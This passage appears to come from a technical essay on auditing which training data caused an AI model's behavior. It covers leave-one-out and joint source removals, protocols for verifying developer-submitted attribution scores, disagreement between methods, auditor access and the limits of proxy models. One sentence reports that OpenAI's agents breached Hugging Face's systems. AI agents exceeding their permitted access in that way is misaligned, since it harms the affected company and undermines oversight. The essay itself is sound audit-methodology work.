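The new conclusion doesn't divide the blame among the vendors, because the outcomes alone can't settle that.

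The audit tested 12 of the 16 subsets, including the developer's five. The other four contain one source each. If no source suppresses the behavior, the auditor can infer that their outcomes are 0. For example, C alone can't produce the behavior because C and D together don't. But testing these four subsets would remove the need for this assumption, and with so few sources the auditor should probably test them. An auditor who had first grouped the sources by content might have gone straight to removing A with B and C with D, and implicated all four sources after eight subsets. Because real outcomes also vary between seeds, an auditor might run each subset three times, which would take 36 runs for this audit and 48 for full enumeration.

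### The same audit with 1,000 units

With 1,000 sources, the leave-one-out scores alone take 1,001 training runs, and removing every pair would take another 499,500, so the auditor has to work with groups. If text similarity and supplier records suggest ten groups, the auditor needs 57 runs to train on everything, on nothing, without each group, and without each pair of groups. The auditor can then split the groups that matter and repeat the process. This finds many causes but rules out almost no sources, because when three groups share the same material, removing any two still leaves it in the third.

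The auditor may also want to check the developer's 1,000 scores without recalculating them. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, give a way to do this in which the auditor's training runs don't increase with the number of units. Measuring how well the scores predict random subsets isn't enough. A developer who paid suppliers according to their scores could halve every score to save money, and the error might still look acceptable. The auditor therefore needs to know how much better the best possible additive scores would do, which Saunshi and colleagues' estimate of the interactions' weight provides. The procedure is as follows:

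1. The auditor sends the developer a list of random subsets and the random seeds to use.
2. The developer trains a model on each subset and returns the models with the scores.
3. The auditor retrains a secretly chosen sample of them and rejects the submission if any model differs.
4. The auditor uses the models to estimate the error of the submitted scores and the lowest error that any additive scores could achieve, and accepts the scores if the two are close.

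If the developer falsified 5% of the models, 60 random checks would catch at least one falsified model with a probability of about 95%. For a tolerance of ε in the mean squared error, the number of runs the auditor must do grows in proportion to 1/ε² with the developer's help and 1/ε³ without it. At ε = 0.05, these terms are 400 and 8,000, before constant factors that could be large. The method also needs training to be exactly repeatable.

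The inclusion rate also matters here, as the four sources show. The developer's zeros amount to predicting that the behavior always occurs. At p = 0.5, their mean squared error is 0.44, compared with 0.11 for the best additive scores, so the auditor rejects the zeros. At p = 0.9, the errors are 0.020 and 0.016, so the zeros pass at any reasonable tolerance. The auditor should therefore choose the rate. Even scores that pass are only close to the best additive ones, which still mispredict the effect of removing both A and B.

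### Disagreement between methods

Attribution methods often disagree. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports that 84% of interview participants ran into conflicting explanations in their daily work. That study covered methods that explain predictions by their inputs, but training data attribution has the same problem. In November 2026, Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods that rely on four kinds of information: gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from other models, and word overlap. Methods that used different kinds of information agreed little. The pattern was similar across seven base models, so an auditor is unlikely to resolve a disagreement by switching models.

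Another test measured whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Plain gradient similarity predicted the rankings of a method that also used the Hessian well, even though the two were almost uncorrelated on average. This is probably because the test fits a separate weight for each prompt, and the weight can be negative, so a reversed ranking counts as a successful prediction. If so, the two methods order documents similarly for some prompts and in reverse for others, and a document that one method ranks as most helpful to an answer could be the most harmful according to the other. An auditor should check the signs of the weights before substituting one method for another.

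Schoenegger and Roth warn that a party may pick the method that suits its claim, and this risk grows with the number of methods available. Suppose each method has a 90% chance of flagging a supplier whose data caused the behavior. If the methods' errors are independent, the chance that at least one misses the supplier is 34% with four methods and 72% with twelve. Naming the method in the audit plan helps, but the report should also list every method that either party ran, including those run before the plan existed. A party can also manipulate the scores themselves, as *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) shows for influence functions.

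Two methods can give different results without conflicting. For example, the leave-one-out effects and Banzhaf values of the four sources differ, but both are exact. Sarpong and Commey suggest reporting a disagreement only after checking that both methods score the same outcome for the same units, that they define a unit's absence in the same way, and that more computation doesn't shrink the difference.

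If the two methods still disagree after these checks, retraining is the best way to resolve the disagreement. The auditor can retrain once without the documents that only the first method ranked highly, and once without an equal number that only the second ranked highly. This distinguishes the methods better than removing each one's full list, since documents that both ranked highly can't help decide between them.

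### What access each check needs

Debates about auditors' access usually focus on the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Bucknall and Chan, 2024) distinguishes black-box access, which allows only queries, from white-box access to weights, activations and gradients, and uses "outside-the-box" for access to training data, code and documentation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that white-box access typically doesn't include the training data. An auditor could therefore have every weight of a model and still be unable to attribute its behavior to a training document.

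| Check | Training data | Model access | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the documents or group similar ones | Yes | None | None |
| Calculate influence scores | Yes | Weights and gradients | None |
| Ablate components, alone and together | No | Weights and activations | None |
| Remove sources, alone and together | A list of sources, if the developer does the training | Queries to the retrained models | One model per removal and seed |
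| Verify submitted scores | Yes, to repeat some of the runs | The models the developer returns | Hundreds of models or more |

An auditor can sometimes substitute one kind of access for another. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied an auditor's model access, number of queries and computing power in three simulated audits. Queries and computing power mattered more for measuring a classifier's bias, while model access was decisive for detecting falsified responses. None of the three audits involved attribution, where some substitutions are impossible. An auditor can't find out what a model trained on other data would do by sending more queries to the deployed model. But an auditor who isn't allowed to see the data can still choose which sources the developer removes, then query the retrained models.

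Auditors can have far less access in practice. After OpenAI's agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the only outside investigation was by three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that the researchers were restricted to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. Under such terms, an auditor could perhaps examine existing scores and request a few ablations, but couldn't test the effect of removing data. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside assessments rely on public information and products. These don't allow any of the checks in the table unless the developer has published the model's weights or training data.

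### When retraining the full model is impossible

A developer won't pretrain a frontier model again for an audit, but the auditor can still use ablations and influence scores to support several kinds of claim, within the limits described earlier. If the behavior appeared during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat only that stage from the model saved before it, which lets the auditor directly test the effect of removing fine-tuning data.

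Claims about removing pretraining data need a substitute experiment. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026) describe the separate risks of two common substitutes in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*. An experiment on a smaller model measures a real effect, but that effect may not carry over to the large model, and only runs at a larger scale can show whether it does. Behaviors that appear only above a certain scale can't be studied this way. Fine-tuning the large model on the suspect documents avoids the scale problem but measures a different effect. For example, models leak more private data after several passes of fine-tuning than after seeing the same data once in pretraining. An auditor who fine-tunes on a dangerous document could similarly overstate what it contributed during pretraining.

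The evidence on using smaller models as proxies for larger ones is mixed. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of several sizes on ten datasets. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model, trained with 175 times less compute, closely tracked those of a 760-million-parameter model. With 370 times less compute, the match was poor on two of six tests. They also calculated TRAK scores on small image classifiers and used them to predict the outputs of a large one. Using proxies up to 1,000 times smaller lowered the LDS only from 0.21 to 0.19. This supports using small proxies, but 0.21 is already low, so it doesn't support relying on the scores themselves. The largest language model in the study is also tiny by current standards.

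Architecture can matter more than size. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) used scores from proxy models to attribute an image classifier's outputs to its training data. Scores from the same network had an LDS of 0.32, and scores from a version with a quarter of the parameters had 0.28. Scores from a different network in the same broad family, with more than twice the parameters, had only 0.10. Training the proxies to imitate the target's outputs made little difference, so an auditor who doesn't know a model's architecture can't make up for that by querying the model.

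Small changes in training can also reverse a proxy's result. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2 on a web dataset and on a version with more duplicates removed. The model trained on the original dataset did better at one learning rate and worse at a slightly higher one. They recommend training proxies at a very low learning rate. When they did so, the proxies' ranking of 23 datasets had a correlation above 0.95 with the ranking from a larger, carefully tuned model.

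Training proxies at a low learning rate is good for ranking datasets but risky for finding interactions. The paper explains the reversals by approximating the change in loss from a single training step as the sum of two terms, one proportional to the learning rate and the other to its square. Gradients from different documents add up in the first term, so any interaction between documents has to come from the second, which shrinks much faster as the learning rate falls. A proxy trained at a low learning rate may therefore make redundant sources look additive.

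Proxies are especially weak evidence for clearing data. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) studies how a model can pick up a trait, such as a preference for an animal, from unrelated data, such as lists of numbers, generated by another model with that trait. The effect was strong in Qwen models, weaker in Gemma, and essentially absent in Ministral. An auditor who used Ministral as the proxy would have found the data harmless. A positive result in a proxy is a good reason to investigate further, because it shows that the data can cause the behavior in at least one model, but a report should never treat a negative result as clearance for a different model.

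### Published checklists

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item reporting checklist covers the model and outcome, the units, the baseline, the meaning of a unit's absence, the sampling method, the axioms the scores satisfy, the approximation error, a sanity check, a test of accuracy or stability, and known failure modes. They wrote it for attributions to a model's inputs, but most items also apply to data and components. Nautiyal's six-item list is narrower and concerns ways gradient methods can appear to work when they don't. It includes comparisons with gradient size and fluency, repeated seeds, and a check that the recorded gradients cover the parameters involved in the behavior. An earlier version of Nautiyal's software recorded only the first 65,536 parameters, which excluded those for the planted word.

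The developer's report on the four sources could satisfy nearly all of Sarpong and Commey's items. The outcome, units and intervention are clear, and the scores are exact. The item on axioms would require the developer to disclose that leave-one-out effects don't add up to the total effect, and the item on failure modes should prompt it to mention redundancy. But the developer could disclose both and still conclude that no source is responsible, because a reporting checklist doesn't restrict what the developer may infer. Nautiyal's list doesn't require retraining either, although Nautiyal's study relied on retraining to confirm that the planted cause was real.

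An audit report therefore needs entries that neither list includes. For each claim, the report should name the test that could have refuted the claim and give the result. It should report the joint removals, including removals of low-scoring units, and list the methods the parties tried but didn't use. It should also state what access the auditor had, as Casper and colleagues recommend, so that readers can tell whether the auditor could have run a missing test.
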